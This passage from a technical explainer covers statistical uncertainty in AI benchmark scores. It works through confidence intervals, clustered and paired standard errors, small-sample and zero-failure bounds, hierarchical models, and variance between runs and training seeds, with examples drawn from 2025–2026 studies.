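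Repeated runs by a single team give a rough idea of how often stated intervals would hold. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The usual formula gives a single run a 95% interval of about ±9 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that interval would contain the score of another run about 77% of the time, below the 83% target. The interval around the lowest score would end at 68%, below the mean of all 23 runs.

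Reruns have to be separate from the result they are checking. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a safety test, scored from 0 to 100, on which a single run of a safe model was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run result. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and the paper concludes that ten runs are enough. But those nine runs were among the ten, and if the result is an average, leaving out one run shifts it by only a ninth of that run's distance from the average (8.3/9 is 0.9). Two independent sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points, close to the smallest of the 5-to-20-point differences the test is meant to detect.

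Re-scoring old answers can produce nearly the same scores, but it is a narrower check because it doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the models answered again. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second AI grader marked nine models' stored answers to cybersecurity questions. It agreed with the first grader on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

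Comparing scores from different organisations comes closer to a real test of the intervals. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists three published scores for the model Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition problems: 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48. The usual 95% interval for a single pass over 30 questions is about ±11 points at this level, though it is unreliable on so few questions. Each score would fall within the interval around either of the others, mainly because the interval is so wide. For GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark, NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard shows 45.34. The usual interval around either score would exclude the other on any benchmark with more than about 57 items.

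*Rollout Cards* (2026) cites an older, more extreme case in which two published scores for the same LLaMA-65B model on MMLU differ by 14.9 points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, so the usual interval is less than ±1 point. Researchers chose these examples because the scores disagreed, so the examples show that large misses happen but not how often intervals fail.

Missing records are a problem here too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 12 have scores from both their developer and an outside group. Of the 5,079 reported results, 98% lack at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Two reports may also agree only because one copied the other. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports,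 and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

User complaints are weak evidence of how often reported scores can be reproduced. In *When Models Meet Users* (2026), about half of 12 benchmark discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face concerned scores that users had trouble reproducing. The sample is tiny, and people whose results match the reported scores have little reason to post.

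A shared database could make it possible to count how often rerun scores fall within the stated intervals. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes one with results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in a common format, which can also store the answers to individual questions. The number of usable pairs of original and rerun scores matters more than the size of the database. If 83% of reruns fell within the interval, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points with 12 pairs, and it would take about 160 pairs to bring that below 3.

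## Uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions

A model might have scored differently if the benchmark's writers had come up with different questions, and rerunning the benchmark doesn't measure this uncertainty. A standard error can account for it, but only under an assumption about where the questions came from.

### A sample that nobody drew

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over that population, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates the opinion of an electorate.

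On this assumption, the polling formula √(p(1 − p)/n) applies directly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, announced in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 1,000 questions for this test, with one run per model. The calculation is therefore:

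standard error: √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) = 0.0148, or 1.48 points

95% confidence interval: 68 ± 1.96 × 1.48 = 68 ± 2.9

The model's average over the imagined population of similar questions probably lies between about 65% and 71%.

Benchmark writers invent or collect questions and keep those that suit their purpose, so the questions are not a random sample. They cannot sample as a pollster does from a list of voters, because no list of all possible questions exists. Zhou took the most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode, and concedes that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. For the test of simple tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. Such prompts are unlikely to be typical of simple tasks.

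A narrower definition of the population makes the assumption easier to accept. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats the tasks in a benchmark as draws from the process that produced and graded them. The interval for HLE-Diamond would then cover the score on further questions that the same people might have written and selected by the same rules. Hardy and colleagues warn that this does not make a benchmark representative of real-world use. *Validity*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, treats representativeness as logically prior to the statistics. Another 9,000 questions of the same kind would shrink the interval to less than ±1 point but would not make the test more relevant to someone who wants help with a tax return.

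### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text, or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misinterprets the passage may get all the questions about it wrong.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. The formula adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

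SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated both the clustered and the ordinary standard error for Anthropic models. On the reading test DROP, which has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,600 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent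 ones.

For groups of equal size, a simpler formula shows what determines the loss. Grouping multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if a model always gets a whole group right or wrong. Kelly and colleagues organised their 544 prompts in families of four, so the design effect for an average over single prompts cannot exceed 4. In the worst case, the ordinary interval would be half as wide as it should be.

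Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate many versions of each school mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, each time from a fixed number of templates, and checked how often 95% intervals contained a small mathematics model's score on the whole pool of problems.

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Hit rate, ordinary interval | Hit rate, resampling whole templates |
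|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The score varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100, but the ordinary interval stayed at about ±7 points throughout. The correlation between versions of the same template, ρ, was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten versions of each template is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. The 100 problems therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 13 independent ones would.

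The last column comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors. This helps a great deal, but the intervals are still too narrow when there are few groups. Qiu found a more extreme failure on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When 40 tasks came from two projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true value 53% of the time. When all 40 came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects.

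Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised the hit rate for average accuracy to between 93% and 98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic samples and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. Public results from ten other systems were enough to estimate ρ for SWE-bench. The correction was much smaller there, with ρ only about 0.04, because two tasks from the same software project are far less alike than two versions of one mathematics problem.

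### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard or easy set shifts both scores in the same direction, so it affects the difference between them less than it affects either score. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of those differences.

One of Miller's invented examples compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on the 5,000 questions of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%, and the correlation between their question scores is 0.5. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

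| | Dreadnought right | Dreadnought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Galleon right | 2,637 | 638 |
| Galleon wrong | 513 | 1,212 |

Only the 1,151 questions on which the models disagree tell us which is better. If Galleon alone is right on b questions and Dreadnought alone on c, the standard error of the gap is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √(1,151 − 125²/5,000) / 5,000 = 0.68 points

The gap is therefore 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 0.96 points and an interval from 0.6 to 4.4. Galleon is ahead by either calculation. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions with the same proportions, however, the paired interval would be 2.5 ± 2.1 and the unpaired one 2.5 ± 3.0, so only the paired interval would exclude zero.

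Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. On the full 5,000 questions, Galleon's interval runs from 64.2% to 66.8% and Dreadnought's from 61.7% to 64.3%. These overlap slightly, even though the evidence for a difference is strong. But the paired calculation requires each model's result on every question, so a reader who has only the two totals can calculate only the wider interval.

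Before running a test, an evaluator can also calculate how many questions it needs. This is called power analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions must be about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one question) / δ²

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three points between two models takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that each model's question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under these assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so the answer should be 727.

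More seriously, the example leaves out luck in the answers, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, and everything else stays the same, the variance rises to 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions. Comparing models that disagree as often as Galleon and Dreadnought would take about 2,000 questions. At that rate of disagreement, a 1,000-question test such as HLE-Diamond can reliably detect only gaps of about four points or more.

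Rankings of many models usually contain some gaps smaller than this. On Zhou's 99 coding problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance, even with a paired analysis. Larger benchmarks separate models better. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. That count includes a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, because comparing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one gap will look real by chance.

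### When the benchmark is small

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 questions right. The formula gives

90 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 90 ± 10.7

or 79.3% to 100.7%, and no model can score above 100%. If the model had answered all 30 correctly, the formula would have given a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

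Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals had a hit rate of only 92.5%, and the rate was lower with fewer questions. Much of the shortfall comes from models with accuracy close to 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has about a 13% chance of getting all 100 questions right, and the formula then gives an interval with no width, which misses the true accuracy. Bootstrap intervals also had too low a hit rate, because resampling 100 right answers produces only right answers.

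Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The normal formula calculates a single standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 of p's own standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for the limits gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

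where p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96. For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 74% to 97%. It extends much further below 90% than above it, because a model with a true accuracy of 75% gives more variable scores than one with a true accuracy of 97%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes which accuracies seem plausible before the test. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, then after S right answers out of n, the model's true accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. For 27 right answers out of 30, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 74% to 96%. The distribution also gives the probability that the true rate exceeds a given limit. For example, if a safety policy sets a limit of 25% on a dangerous task and a model succeeds on 27 of 100 attempts, the probability that its true rate exceeds the limit is about 70%.

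The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the method's prior exactly matched the distribution from which Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies. The same applies to their simulation of grouped questions, where a Bayesian model of the groups reached the right hit rate at every size, unlike clustered standard errors and the other methods. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those from the normal formula.

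The Wilson interval did not have that advantage, and separate evidence supports it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares it with an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which is slightly wider than the one from the normal formula.

| Questions | Simulated data: t / Wilson | Real evaluation data: t / Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72% / 96% | 86% / 96% |
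| 30 | 84% / 96% | 92% / 96% |
| 50 | 88% / 95% | 94% / 96% |
| 100 | 91% / 95% | 95% / 96% |

On the real data, the two methods are almost equal by 100 questions. The Wilson intervals had a better hit rate on this data even though they were narrower on average. For a benchmark such as HLE-Diamond, the choice of method makes no practical difference. The Wilson interval for a score of 68% on 1,000 questions is 65.0% to 70.8%.

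### Failures that never occurred

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should almost never happen, and a model may pass every trial. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. After 1,000 it could be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

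This is a one-sided 95% bound. The exact two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues describe, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n. Both limits require independent trials. If 300 prompts are ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the model always treats the versions alike, n is 30 and the one-sided bound is about 10%. The trials must also resemble real use. Results from polite prompts would be weak evidence of how often the model fails when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

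### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators who reject the imagined population can still calculate a standard error, but for a different quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions similar to those in the benchmark.

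The estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is not. Write pᵢ for the model's chance of answering question i correctly. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Uncertainty about generalized accuracy includes both parts, but uncertainty about benchmark accuracy includes only the first because the questions stay the same. Suppose a model with 68% on HLE-Diamond always answers 600 questions correctly, always fails 240 and has an even chance on the other 160. The first part is then 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and the interval for benchmark accuracy is ±1.2 points, compared with ±2.9 for generalized accuracy. To estimate the first part, an evaluator needs repeated answers to the same questions.

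Whether to treat benchmark questions as a fixed set or as a sample from a wider population depends on the purpose. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the fixed set appropriate for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population appropriate when the problems stand in for other tasks. But some comparisons are also about other tasks. A company choosing a model for its own work needs to account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, while someone who only wants to know which model leads on HLE-Diamond can ignore it.

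Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives every AI system a skill θ and every question an easiness b, and adds them on the log-odds scale:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ + b

Question easiness, b, varies randomly, usually following a normal distribution. Fitting the model estimates each system's skill, each question's easiness and the spread of easiness across questions. Averaging p over this distribution gives a system's expected accuracy on new questions from the same population.

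The researchers applied this approach to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the findings, the usual interval around a simple average was much too wide for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The interval was valid for generalized accuracy, but averaging several answers per question narrowed it, and the mixed model narrowed it further, with similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

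The mixed model also showed differences between questions that don't appear in an average score. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. A benchmark that uses such labels to balance easy and hard questions may therefore not be balanced for AI models.

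On BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. More questions would therefore be especially useful for the table task, while repeated answers would help more with the logic task.

### Sharing information between groups of questions

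*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the same idea to several levels. Answers are grouped by question, questions by subdomain (such as one coding test), and subdomains by domain (such as coding). Its hierarchical Bayesian models estimate all these levels together and are meant for expensive tests with little data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

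The main device is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each group towards the average of all groups. In a simple version with bell curves,

estimate = w × group's own score + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true scores between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own score. Suppose a model averages 80% overall, groups typically differ by 10 points, and the model scores 60% on a group of 20 questions. The standard error is 11 points, w is 0.45, and the estimate becomes 71%. With 500 questions in the group, w would be 0.95 and the estimate 61%. Partial pooling therefore mostly corrects small groups, whose extreme scores often owe something to luck.

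In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. A simple average that weighted the domains equally would also be midway. The interval is wider because the model aims to generalize beyond these two domains. It treats them as a sample from a larger population of domains, and a sample of two provides little information about that population.

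The prior in this example puts the standard deviation between domains at around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is 2 or 3 percentage points for scores near 50%. The two domains differed by 37 points, but there were thousands of answers, so the prior had little effect on the estimates. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.1, however, a domain with only 20 questions and a score near 50% would have a w of about 0.05, so its estimate would come almost entirely from the other domains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which matters most for the small tests they have in mind.

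When the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four tests, the hierarchical model led to the same conclusion as ordinary t-tests. Both methods showed clear differences on the same two tests, one of data-science coding and one of yes-or-no questions. The hierarchical model was more useful on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, where a model's repeated attempts at a task usually all passed or all failed. A version that gave each task its own chance of success fitted these results better than one that did not, so the researchers could use the results to compare the two versions' assumptions instead of just stating them.

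One of their rules for comparing models is that two models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely within the other's. This is unsafe because a model tested on only ten questions has an interval wide enough to contain those of many better and worse models. Models can therefore be judged equal when there is too little data to tell them apart.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes about the questions | Where it can mislead |
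|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | Independent draws, and plenty of them | Small benchmarks, scores near 0% or 100%, related questions |
| Wilson interval | Independent draws | Related questions |
| Clustered standard error | Independent groups, and plenty of them | Benchmarks with few groups |
| Mixed model | Independent questions whose difficulty follows a chosen distribution | Difficulties that don't fit the distribution |
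| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Similar groups at each level, plus a prior | Small groups that really are unusual |

The simple formula is good enough for a large benchmark of unrelated questions, and the more elaborate methods mainly add precision or detail. For 30 questions, the Wilson interval is an easy improvement on the simple formula. If the questions are related and come from only a few sources, calculations on the benchmark's own results cannot make up for the missing sources, so the evaluator needs either earlier data, as Qiu proposes, or a prior.

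None of these methods corrects for a biased choice of questions, but drawing questions from more benchmarks can make the results less dependent on the peculiarities of any one. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably nine benchmarks for AI agents would rank models across varied tasks. They defined reliability as the share of variation in the models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. This projection treats the nine benchmarks as a random sample of current agent benchmarks, which is the same kind of assumption as Miller's super-population, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

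## Variation between runs and between training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. During an evaluation, it fixes the random choices a trained model makes as it writes its answers, so changing the seed gives another run of the same model. Changing the seed used in training gives a different model, because that seed fixes choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. "Results over three seeds" could therefore mean results from three runs of one model or from three separately trained models.

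Suppose a training method produces models whose true average scores have a standard deviation of σ_train from one training seed to the next, and any one model's score has a standard deviation of σ_run from run to run. If researchers train k models and run each of them r times, the standard error of the method's average score on those questions is

√( σ_train²/k + σ_run²/(k × r) )

If σ_train is 4 points and σ_run is 1 point, the standard error is 4.0 points with 100 runs of a single model, but 2.1 points with one run each of four models trained from different seeds.

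A company that sells access to one fixed model has little reason to report σ_train. Its customers will use that exact model, so they need to know how much its results vary between runs, but not how another seed would have performed. If the company trained several versions and released the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck, and the company should test the chosen model again on new questions. A paper that claims a training method works needs results from several trained models, because the claim covers models that other people will train. The same applies to a company that credits a new training technique for its model's improvement.

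### Why one model's runs differ

A language model writes its answer in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it gives every possible token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the software picks the first one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the token with the highest score.

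Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable, but this can lower the score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on three mathematics benchmarks and found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. The order may change with the type of chip, or with the number of users' requests that a server processes together in one batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.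 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, batch size and the scheduling of calculations on the chip as reasons why runs differ at a temperature of zero.

The practical effect of hardware is harder to estimate. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five groups of servers, average scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. But single runs of these models have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.9. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points by chance alone. The 6-point difference could therefore easily be chance, and the 8-point difference is only weak evidence of a hardware effect.

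AI agents' results can also vary because a website changes between runs, a tool fails, or a simulated customer phrases a reply differently. A small early difference, such as opening a different page, may lead an agent to follow a different plan for the rest of the run. The scores of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability, and finds that researchers have been uneven in adopting the statistical tools to deal with them.

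### Repeated runs of a fixed model

Some benchmarks give a model nearly the same score on every run. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) ran one model three times at a temperature of zero on *VANTAGE-Bench*, which tests how well models interpret images and video, mostly from fixed cameras. The table compares the spread of the model's scores across runs with the standard error due to the choice of test items, calculated by dividing the half-width of the reported 95% interval by 1.96.

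| Task | Standard deviation over three runs | Standard error from choice of items |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying events | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions about videos | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Pointing to objects | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Captioning events with times | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Tracking an object | 0.40 | 1.5 |

On the 1,195 video questions, a standard deviation of 0.09 points is about one answer. Bhat and colleagues had also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so there was less text in which small differences could build up. They warn against using these small spreads to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same items. For event verification, the uncertainty from the choice of items is more than ten times the variation between runs.

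Models that reason at length at higher temperatures vary far more. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) studied a method that trains a model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The model answers each problem many times, then learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a solution with the most common answer. They treated evaluation seeds and training seeds separately. To measure variation between runs, they tested fixed models with three evaluation seeds each, at a temperature of 0.6, and averaged scores over 32 answers to each problem. Even so, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from another competition, AMC 2023.

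With one answer per problem, the standard deviation would be about 5.7 (√32) times as large, or 4 to 7 points on AIME 2024. That is enough to change the order of many models in a ranking.

Gkountouras and colleagues treat differences of a point or less on a 30-problem test as noise. This rule is too lenient, because if two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and even a gap of 2.5 points could be luck. For their main comparisons, they used a stricter method, a bootstrap interval for the gap.

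Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and none in their main table of results exceeds 9.0. Most of the standard deviations for AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, in line with the estimate from the other mathematics study.

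One recommendation is to run small benchmarks at least ten times. Averaging over ten runs reduces noise a lot, but small gaps can still be due to chance. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it has to be about 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The researchers then used repeated runs to check published gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The table shows four of the models they tested and the model all four started from. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

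| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters) | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

Open-RS's reported gains of 10% to 15% disappeared in the new test. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that, of the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR was robustly better across benchmarks. They may have been slightly too strict with the others. An ordinary t-test on the figures in the table gives p ≈ 0.02 for STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 and p ≈ 0.03 for FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025, although they counted neither as significant. With so many models and benchmarks, however, a few results like these could occur by chance.

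A larger limitation is that each training method had only one released model at this size, or at most a few variants. Running that model ten times can show whether it is better than the starting model, but not whether the method would work again with a new training seed. The study's conclusion that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning "are still lacking" therefore needs evidence from retrained models.

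### Models trained again from new seeds

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error, so chance events early in training change the experience it learns from later. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found these methods highly sensitive to seeds, and a 2024 paper that suggested reliable comparisons would take an infeasible amount of computing. Earlier research on other kinds of machine learning, including language models, also argued that variation between training runs should have its own error bar.

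A recent example comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who trained language models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks comparing training data and schedules by their scores on a 1,000-item test. Then they trained one version of a 36-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The seed controlled the starting values of the small set of parameters they were training and the order of the examples. At a temperature of zero and on the same items, the three models scored as follows:

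| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores have a standard deviation between seeds of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this variation as roughly twice their sampling error of ±3.4 points. If that figure is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times that. The result overturned five conclusions Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written.

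The model trained with seed 43 often failed to give its answer in the requested format, which probably explains part of its low score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one training run in three may fail this way. One failure in three runs is very weak evidence for that rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%.

They also calculated how many training seeds a fair comparison would need. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

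n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ_train / Δ )²

trained models. With σ_train at 4.4 points, this comes to about 11 models per method for their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of σ_train, however. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number needed to detect the 6.3-point difference could be anywhere from three to about 400.

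Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trust only one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of training recipe. It is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair (p = 0.0008). Some other properties hardly changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

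Training variation was far smaller in the mathematics study. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained their model three times on the AMC problems, it scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8, a sample standard deviation of 0.4 points. The variation was smaller possibly because their training took only about a dozen steps, while the Greek training took more than 1,800. The two studies also used different tests, and the mathematics study averaged scores over 32 answers per problem. Researchers therefore can't safely reuse a value of σ_train from another method.

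Scores from retrained models also include run-to-run variation. On AIME 2024, four separately trained models scored 44.6, 46.0, 46.2 and 42.6, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Testing the first model with different evaluation seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.2. Subtracting the evaluation variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of √(1.7² − 1.2²), or about 1.2 points, for training. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few runs, but it suggests that training and sampling contributed about equally.

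### At least one success or success every time

Standard deviations of whole scores don't show whether a model fails on the same items each time. Two measures with confusingly similar names do. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators average both over the items. If a model solves an item with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

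pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Two systems can both average 80% even if one has an 80% chance of solving each item and the other always solves the same 80% of items and fails the rest.

| System | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every item | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves the same 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

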